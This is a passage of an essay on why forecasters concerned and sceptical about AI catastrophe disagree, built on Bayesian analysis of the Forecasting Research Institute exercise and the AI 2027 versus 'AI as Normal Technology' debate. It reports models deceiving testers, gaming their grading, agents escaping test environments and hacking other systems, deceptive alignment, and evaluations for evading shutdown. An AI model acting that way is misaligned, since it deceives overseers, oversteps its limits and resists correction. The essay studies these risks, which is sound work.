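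But the sceptics' low starting point doesn't fully explain why they moved so little. If the median sceptic had given the arguments a likelihood ratio of 10, their estimate would have risen from 0.10% to 1%. It rose only to 0.12%, so the typical sceptic apparently found the arguments weak. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the exercise commented that the failure to move people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the case for concern is not good enough. The reader would have concluded something different if the superforecasters had all risen to 1% or 2%, which would have taken a ratio of about 10 to 20 for the median sceptic.

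The reader's inference is reasonable only if the arguments were new to the sceptics. A likelihood ratio close to 1 can mean that an argument is weak or that the listener has already taken it into account. The sceptics had spent months on the earlier tournament, and the concerned participants worked on the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues remark that the groups began with different priors and got little new evidence about AI from discussion and from reading comments. If so, correct reasoning would produce small updates on both sides, and we can learn little from them about how either group would respond to new facts.

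### How conditional forecasts measure a crux

The institute asked participants to look for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the resulting questions, and about an hour each on four.

For each question, a participant gave two numbers: the chance that the event would happen, and their estimate of catastrophe if it did. Their estimate if it did not happen follows from these, because a Bayesian's expected posterior must equal their prior. If H is the catastrophe and C is the event,

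P(H|not-C) = ( P(H) − P(C) × P(H|C) ) / ( 1 − P(C) )

Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance and the event a 35% chance, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 28% if the event happened. They must then lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't.

The *value of information* of a question is how much a person expects its answer to tell them about the catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, on which a person's uncertainty at probability p is

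−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. In the example, the person's uncertainty would fall by about 2% on average, whereas learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

An event that would greatly alarm someone can score badly on this measure if they think it very unlikely. The median sceptic said their estimate would rise to 1.3% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

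Anyone with a very low estimate can give only a small chance to ever holding a much higher one. A sceptic at 0.1% cannot coherently give more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Someone at 0.12% can give at most a 0.24% chance of ever reaching 50%. Such a person cannot think the answer to any question is likely to bring them into agreement with the concerned group.

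The next table shows how much of their uncertainty the median member of each group expected some of the questions to remove.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
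| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |

These numbers are small, though they were larger for each participant's own best question. Learning the answer to it would remove about 5% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and almost 10% of the median sceptic's. The concerned group's top questions were mostly about whether researchers can keep AI systems under control, while the sceptics' were more often about lethal technology and AI systems seeking power. Research that settled one group's main uncertainties might therefore do little to persuade the other.

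### The question that narrowed the gap most

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much the answer to each question would be expected to narrow or widen the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of a concerned participant and a sceptic. The most useful question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation. It was the best question for 49 pairs, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, while the runner-up was best for seven.

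The pair for whom its effect was typical have the aliases Yael, who is concerned, and Blake, who is a sceptic.

| | Yael | Blake | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Estimate if evaluators report it | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they do not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The gap would widen if evaluators reported these abilities, and narrow if they did not. Rosenberg and colleagues average the two outcomes by combining Yael's and Blake's forecasts of the finding into a single chance of about 22%. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure they use to rank the questions, the answer would remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement.

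It is mostly Blake who expects even that modest narrowing. Yael must expect her own estimate to average 22.9%, and by her forecasts Blake's would average 0.20%, so she expects the gap to stay almost the same. Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does, so he expects her estimate to fall to about 21.1% on average. As in Kartik and colleagues' theorem, each expects the other to move closer, but Blake's estimate is so low that the movement Yael expects from him is too small to notice.

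The two groups also disagree about what the finding would mean. The median sceptic gave it a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and the group's median estimate of catastrophe would stay at 25%. Some concerned participants thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

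### Answers that would push people further apart

The question of whether alignment researchers would become much less worried was the most informative one for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said that the result would not change their estimates at all. In the typical pair, Riley, who was concerned, gave catastrophe a 30% chance. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the researchers became much less worried and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate was very close to zero, would not change it in either case.

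Riley thinks there is a 20% chance that the researchers will change their minds, and so expects no change in the gap on average. Claire thinks the chance is only 1%, so she expects Riley's estimate to rise to 33.6% on average, further from hers. This is possible because they disagree about whether the researchers' opinions are evidence.

The longer-range question of whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 is an even clearer example of a second unknown. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups were split. Some participants thought the growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people had learned to control powerful AI. People who agree that AI will cause rapid growth may therefore still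 draw opposite conclusions about the risk.

### How far to trust the conditional forecasts

People may not know how they would react to events. Concerned participants first spent ten minutes considering what they would think if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two events, and their median estimate of catastrophe was 37%. When they considered a version of the question for an hour, the median was 17%, below their unconditional estimate. As a group, they had gone from treating such events as evidence for catastrophe to treating them as evidence against it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

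Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but three of them became less worried during the exercise because of the political response to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues point out this inconsistency and also warn that few of the questions ranked reliably above the others. The 5% figure is therefore a rough estimate of what the best question would achieve. The broader finding that no question came anywhere near closing the gap is more reliable.

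Part of the reason may be that the forecasters considered each question separately. Nobody forecast several surprising events happening together, which could change people's views much more than any single event would.

### Views over longer horizons

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the human population and AI causing average life satisfaction to fall below 4 out of 10.

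| Median chance of at least one such outcome | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each is a separate median.)

The concerned group's odds of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 208 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes, the ratio was only about 6.5 before 2100 and about 1.6 over the whole thousand years. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how soon things will go wrong and how badly.

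The two groups' total chances of "something bad" look similar, but the groups expected very different things. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher median chance, 4% against 2%, to a large fall in well-being by 2100 caused by people misusing AI. The groups also disagreed about timing, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do this decade.

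The median forecast in both groups was roughly a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". Sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would take longer to develop than software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

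### Different starting points about how the world works

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups also disagree about matters beyond AI. Many sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while many concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim is extraordinary: that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans will go on surviving alongside something much more intelligent than they are.

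One concerned participant, with the alias Teshi, described two ways of reasoning about the risk. "Default-success" reasoning assumes that a catastrophe requires a series of things to go wrong. If there are four, each with a 30% chance given the ones before, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8%. "Default-failure" reasoning assumes that survival requires a series of things to go right. If there are four, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, humanity has only a 41% chance of surviving. Both calculations are valid, and no step in either seems absurd on its own. The disagreement is over whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires a series of events.

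These are background theories, and they affect both people's initial estimates and how they interpret new evidence about AI. Someone who expects society to correct its mistakes may see an early accident as a useful warning, while someone who doubts this may see it as the first of many.

The groups also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about why. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, because precedent is against them. Another asked whether the concerned group trust such arguments on other subjects too, since trusting them only about AI might be special pleading. Researchers could test this by giving both groups multi-step arguments about unrelated questions that will resolve within a year or two.

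### How other opponents have fared

The exercise was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree or to test who is right. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in the behavioural sciences. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and about 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. In many of these cases, the scholars had learned when each side's theory held, but neither side had given up its own.

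None of the scholars who responded to the survey said that the results had favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Isch and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including motivated reasoning and that people whose theories did badly were less likely to respond. All the respondents had also finished or nearly finished their projects, so the real rate of changed minds may well be lower.

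By comparison, half of the 22 AI forecasters moved towards the other side, as six concerned participants lowered their estimates and five sceptics raised theirs. But the two figures measure different things, because the scholars reported whether they thought anyone's beliefs had shifted, while the forecasters gave numbers that could register a tiny change.

A more important difference is that the scholars had usually designed new studies together and seen the results, while the AI forecasters had only arguments, existing evidence and the news. If opponents seldom abandon their theories even after running a seemingly decisive experiment together, two months of discussing events decades away was unlikely to change the forecasters' views much.

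### Rival explanations of the lack of movement

The groups may have hardly changed their views because they updated correctly on evidence that was weak or already familiar. Shallow engagement, group loyalty or the lack of any date by which someone will be proved wrong could also explain the result.

The exercise makes *shallow engagement* a less likely explanation for the disagreement. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on it, and in a survey at the end, each group summarised the other's best arguments mostly accurately. But a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that survival would require many things to go right. The concerned group left out two of the sceptics' main points, that 2100 is too soon and that there is little evidence AI systems will want to harm people. These omissions matter because they concern the assumptions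 on which the groups seem to differ most.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because they can rule out the possibility that the sceptics had never heard the case for concern, but not the possibility that a deeper understanding, which might take longer than two months to develop, would have changed more minds.

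The data do much less to rule out *group loyalty*. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants may want to keep agreeing with their colleagues, or they may think their colleagues reason well and would change their minds only for a good reason. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but say they cannot yet separate the two. An experiment could help by attributing the same new argument to a superforecaster for some participants and to an alignment researcher for others. Even then, people might respond differently because they had good grounds for trusting one source more.

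Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that disagreement persisted in the earlier tournament because nobody will score the forecasts until 2100, so participants have little to lose by keeping a view they like. Most evidence that anyone can forecast well comes from questions that resolve within two years, and many participants stressed how speculative their own estimates were.

A lack of feedback doesn't seem to fully explain which questions divided the groups. If it did, they should have agreed on questions with earlier deadlines and disagreed most about the distant future. They agreed on some questions about 2030, but their medians on the METR question were 25% and 1%. Their forecasts were also closer for the next thousand years than for the period to 2100, even though feedback on the longer forecasts is more remote. These comparisons involve different outcomes, so they don't show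 that feedback is irrelevant.

None of this shows that the participants updated correctly. To test that, the institute would have had to ask them beforehand how likely the other side was to produce arguments as good as the ones they heard. But the conditional forecasts allow a later test of the same kind. Yael's two forecasts imply that her probability should be 19.4% if evaluators have not reported the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. If they haven't, and her probability is still 22.9%, she will need to justify it by pointing to something else that has happened since her forecasts.

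## How far evidence about AI separates high-risk from low-risk views

The forecasters who argued about AI in 2023 saw few new facts during their debate. Since then, models have improved faster than most people predicted, researchers have caught some of them deceiving their testers, and a few have escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Whether this should bring concerned and sceptical people closer depends on how likely each side thought such events would be if the risk were high, and how likely if it were low. Those estimates depend on each side's background theory of AI, and two groups of writers have set out rival theories in detail.

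### Two background theories of AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the low-risk theory in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and at a similar pace, over decades. A new AI method affects society only after people have built products with it, adopted them and reorganized their work around them, and each step takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

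Narayanan and Kapoor also use this slowness in their argument about safety. They argue that organizations give a system more responsibility only after it has handled less important work, so one that took commands too literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with large decisions. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can still stop AI systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe.

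The best-known statement of the high-risk theory is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a Californian research group, published in the same month. In the scenario, companies automate AI research itself, progress accelerates sharply, and AI becomes better than people at virtually every task within about two years. In the worse of its two endings, as *Prospect* magazine summarizes it, people ignore warnings that the AI is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, and it kills most of humanity with a bioweapon. The scenario dates the attack to mid-2030. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without first aligning it.

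These theories resemble the starting assumptions of the 2023 forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* describes the sceptics as expecting gradual change in a resilient world and the concerned experts as expecting abrupt shifts.

In November 2025, the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their theory will have failed or stopped being useful. Both groups said that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous.

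Some of the authors had met that July for a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised when they couldn't. If the two sides give near-term events about the same probability, the likelihood ratio between their theories is close to 1 for those events. Both sides could then watch several years of AI progress, update correctly, and still disagree about as much as before.

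### Which premises divide the two sides

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the dispute in public arguments about AI. They used several language models to break down arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. They compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. For each pair, they used the models to look for *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all their other differences.

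| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers spent much of their time on current facts but disagreed about them relatively little. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and points out that nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

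Koçak and colleagues sum up the existential-risk debate as "Design versus Emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists see it as a process whose abilities and failures no one can fully foresee.

The label depends partly on judgment, because the researchers matched the two sides' arguments themselves. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models also had to supply at least one premise the speaker had left unstated. However, two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. Guests on one podcast are also not a representative sample of people with views on AI risk. But the main finding agrees with that of the 2023 exercise, which used a very different method.

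Koçak and colleagues suggest that evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts as it comes in, and that research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes. That is true only where the two sides expect different results. Their expectations differ much more for some kinds of evidence than for others.

### Fast progress and the arrival of advanced AI

People have made different forecasts of how soon advanced AI will arrive, and events have shown some of them to be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

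Todd's own predictions were also too low. In March 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey with a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same survey was 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

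The forecasters who wrote AI 2027 have moved their dates both later and earlier. When they published the scenario, three of them gave median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. Seven months later, at the time of the joint statement, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Then, in November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened its forecasts. Everyone who wrote the update now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. People who took every development as a sign that AI was coming sooner would not have pushed their dates back in 2025.

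To see how much such evidence should change estimates of catastrophe, suppose two people both raise their estimate of the chance that advanced AI will arrive early from 30% to 70%. The first thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% if AI arrives early and 15% if it arrives late. The second thinks the chances are 0.2% and 0.1%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival, both people | 30% | 70% |
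| First person's chance of catastrophe | 18% | 22% |
| Second person's chance of catastrophe | 0.13% | 0.17% |

The evidence favors early arrival by a likelihood ratio of 5.4 but favors catastrophe by only about 1.3, so two people can come to agree about when advanced AI will arrive and still disagree widely about what will happen next. The evidence would matter more to someone whose low estimate of the risk rested mainly on AI being far away.

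In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their theory, because they expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities grow quickly. They also say that disappointment with a new model should not persuade people to adopt their theory. They name one technical development that would make them more likely to be wrong, which is AI that improves itself. At the time, they thought researchers were nowhere close to this.

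The AI Futures Project's main evidence for its new dates was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. This estimate is closer than any benchmark score to the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor said would count against their view. But they had also predicted that AI would gradually take over more of AI development, so a moderate speed-up fits both theories. A self-reinforcing speed-up would fit only the AI Futures Project's theory.

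In the joint statement, both groups wrongly expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science, and had found the core algorithm with no human input. The result counts in favour of the AI 2027 group's view of the pace of progress, because that group had agreed to the shared forecast "only barely". But Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply mainly to work that requires experiments on people or trials in real organizations, and computers can check a proof without either.

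### How quickly people are adopting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor report that as more evidence about AI adoption comes out, each side seems to become more certain of its own interpretation. If so, the two sides are polarizing over something people can measure now, which ought to be easier to agree about than the future.

One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market release, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. Many people have cited this as proof that people are adopting AI unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of these people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also note that computers were expensive, while people could try a chatbot for free.

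The second unknown is which measure of adoption predicts AI's effects on the economy. Each new survey will look like evidence of a rapid transformation to someone who counts users and of a slow one to someone who counts hours of use. The two sides could narrow this disagreement by choosing a measure in advance. Revenue is one candidate, since customers are less likely to keep paying for something they don't use. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by his count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

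### How models behave in tests

Evidence about safety is harder to interpret than evidence about speed, because each theory can explain most of what people have seen so far.

| Observation | High-risk reading | Low-risk reading |
|---|---|---|
| Models mostly behave well | They are too weak to do harm, or are hiding their aims | Developers are making AI reliable |
| Tests catch deception or cheating | Training produces the wrong aims | Testing finds faults, and developers can fix them |
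| People contain a serious incident | A worse one is coming | Safeguards work |
| No catastrophe has happened | AI is not powerful enough yet | People can control AI |

On the high-risk theory, good behaviour is only slightly reassuring. An AI system whose goals differed from its makers' would have a reason to act as they wished until it was powerful enough to resist them, a possibility known as *deceptive alignment*. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who expect superintelligence see deceptive alignment as "a ticking time bomb". They themselves call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They take researchers' discovery of some deception in leading models as a sign that testing works. They also argue that better AI helps to detect deception, and that developers have the advantage of being able to examine a model's internal workings.

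The two sides also interpret cheating by AI models differently. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. The worry, *Forbes Australia* reported, is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an early example of the same fault, an AI agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. They think agents trained this way will be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

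A finding that a model cheats therefore does little by itself to show who is right. More informative evidence would show whether cheating becomes rarer or more common as models improve, and whether the models that cheat most are also the most useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheating to make agents ineffective, which would give companies a strong commercial reason to eliminate it. That reason would evidently not be enough if companies kept selling highly capable agents that continued to cheat.

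### What a contained incident shows

In December 2026, Reuters reported that the European Commission was planning to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. No catastrophe followed, and people with high-risk and low-risk views can both find support in these incidents.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their account of AI's slow effects on jobs, but thinks AI's unexpected and dangerous abilities make it unlike earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of the internet, in which teenagers could bring down leading websites and self-spreading programs did billions of dollars of damage. People responded by improving software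 and security practices rather than restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause a similar period of disruption, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. On their theory, society should expect a series of harmful but survivable incidents on the way to better defences.

One incident can push people in opposite directions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are two theories about contained incidents. On the first, they are warnings, and such an incident has a probability of 0.8 if AI risk is high and 0.4 if it is low. On the second, they show that safeguards work, and the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6. Nobody is certain which theory is right, so each person averages the probabilities from the two.

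| | Incident if risk is high | Incident if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Belief that risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure incidents are warnings | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.79 | 20% → 31% |
| 90% sure incidents show safeguards working | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1% → 0.6% |

The two people have polarized after a single incident, as Plous's participants did after reading about a nuclear breakdown. The first person's odds were about 25 times the second's before the incident and about 73 times after it.

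The incident is also weak evidence about which theory is correct. The first person goes from 90% to 89% sure that incidents are warnings, and the second goes from 90% to 93% sure that they show safeguards working, so counting more incidents would settle the question slowly.

If contained incidents lower the estimate of the second person in the example, a period without any should raise it slightly, from 1% to about 1.5%. It is a mistake to be reassured both by contained incidents and by their absence.

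How people contained an incident could be more informative than the fact that they did. The second theory gains support if a safeguard designed for that purpose stopped the agent, and the first gains support if an engineer happened to notice something odd in a log. Reports on how hard AI is to control are useful for the same reason. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI each have unreleased models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. That report counts against their claim much more directly than a tally of incidents would.

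### The absence of a catastrophe so far

AI has not caused a catastrophe, but hardly anyone on either side expected one by now. Even in the worse ending of AI 2027, the catastrophe does not come until mid-2030. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and thinks that if one is coming, there was a 2% chance it would have happened already. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, so their estimate should fall only to 19.7%.

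*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that AI's effects on society may be gradual at first, but that this would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. This limited point is right, because the joint statement shows that both sides expected a gradual start.

But the absence of a takeover will become much stronger evidence if people build the kind of AI that the high-risk theory is about. Christiano's forecast has a short deadline. Someone might give AI takeover a 40% chance this century and think that, if it happens, there is a 75% chance it will happen in the next three years. If three years pass without one, their estimate should fall to about 14%. Someone who still said 40% would need new evidence that the risk is high, and could not justify the number just by saying that a takeover hasn't happened yet.

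### Whether many weak signs add up

Each of these observations may be weak, but there are many of them. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 58. They would move the median concerned forecaster of 2023 from 20% to 94%, and the median sceptic from 0.12% to 6.5%. The weakness of each piece would therefore not justify leaving the sceptic's estimate unchanged, because together they would raise it more than 50-fold.

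This calculation requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, which means that once you know whether the risk is high, learning about one doesn't help you predict the others. Ten reports of models gaming their grades are not independent if they all have the same cause. Suppose the cause is some feature of how companies train AI, which has a 90% chance of being present if the risk is high and a 60% chance if it is low. Knowing for certain that the feature is present would have a ratio of 1.5. If the reports bear on the risk only by showing that it is present, their combined ratio cannot exceed 1.5, however many reports there are, and the concerned forecaster would reach at most 27%.

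Real evidence about AI lies in between. Tests of model behaviour, the performance of safeguards in real incidents, the speed of AI research and the response of governments are at least partly independent of one another. Four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a forecast of 20% to 56% and a forecast of 0.12% to 0.6%. Reassuring evidence adds up in the same way. If six of ten independent pieces were alarming and the other four equally reassuring, the two forecasters would finish at 36% and 0.27%.

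Anyone who claims that the evidence has become overwhelming therefore has to show that it comes from separate sources, and anyone who dismisses it has to show that it doesn't. More evidence of the same kind may not help resolve the disagreement, as Vera and Tom found with their detectors.

### Theories that can explain anything

A theory that makes every outcome likely gains no support from any of them. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another.

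A concerned person might find good behaviour in a test barely reassuring because they think a model has an 80% chance of behaving well if the risk is high and a 90% chance if it is low. Seeing good behaviour should then lower their estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 20% to 18%. Bad behaviour, which is twice as likely if the risk is high, should raise it from 20% to 33%. These updates are consistent, but it would be inconsistent to treat bad behaviour as alarming and good behaviour as no reassurance at all, however clever the model might be at hiding its aims.

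The same rule applies to sceptics. If they take finding deception as evidence that testing works, then failing to find any should slightly lower their confidence that it does. Narayanan and Kapoor follow the rule when it comes to new models, since they refuse to count either a breakthrough or a disappointment in their favour. The drawback is that their theory cannot gain credibility from how good the next model is.

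Evidence could count against either theory, because both groups have made claims that could turn out to be false. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expect methods for detecting deception to improve along with AI. In the joint statement, the AI 2027 team says it expects methods of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Researchers could test these last two claims by training a series of increasingly capable models to deceive in known ways and measuring how often monitoring systems catch them. A steady catch rate would favour the low-risk theory, while a falling rate would favour the high-risk theory. Both groups said in 2025 that they were working on ways to tell early which of their two predicted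 futures is unfolding.

### What weak evidence does not excuse

If the evidence hardly distinguishes between high and low risk, both sides are right to change their estimates only slightly. But that doesn't show that 20% or 0.12% was a reasonable starting estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has good reasons for a numerical estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from many similar accidents, and poker players can calculate their chances from the rules. Nobody has a useful set of past cases or a precise model for AI catastrophe, so estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. People often use this argument against high estimates, such as 20%, but it applies equally to low ones, such as 0.12%.

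In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies that risk managers often have to rely on rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither figure came from a large number of launches, but the managers would have done better to take the engineers seriously.

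Price's main principle is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. For a threat to the whole species, Price suggests a very rough upper limit of about 1 in 10 million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is 12,000 times that. By this standard, even the sceptics' estimate is far too high to ignore, and the two groups disagree less about whether to take the risk seriously than one would expect from their estimates.

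The principle determines how much caution a given probability calls for, but not which probability is right or which precautions to take. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power and create single points of failure if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They prefer measures that would help in either case, such as protecting whistleblowers and funding research on risks.

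A good forecasting record might also justify a prior, and it is a common reason for trusting superforecasters' low estimates. Todd's results weaken that reason, since superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than experts. The low estimates could still be right, because someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve but correctly judge whether it will kill everyone. Company leaders predicted the speed of progress best, but nobody proposes adopting their views on safety for that reason.

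Narayanan and Kapoor also make two claims that appear to conflict. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could reveal whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers measured its path more precisely. Later in the same essay, they write that the differences between the two worldviews are "unlikely to be empirically resolved". Both claims can be true if research could settle the question for someone who accepted a particular theory of what the results meant, but the two sides don't accept the same theory. The asteroid case differs because everyone agreed on how to interpret the measurements.

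### Stating ignorance instead of one probability

A single probability can also hide why people disagree. Lohn (2026) proposes in a CSET brief, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, that experts state separately how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they do not know.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your *Belief* in rolling a star, a technical term for the evidence in its favour, is 1/6, because you know that at least one side has a star. Its *Plausibility*, which is whatever the evidence has not ruled out, is 4/6, because you know that only two sides are blank. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is your ignorance. If someone asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

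For AI, an expert would give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Lohn gets a probability from these by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. Two groups with very different probabilities could then have exactly the same Belief in catastrophe:

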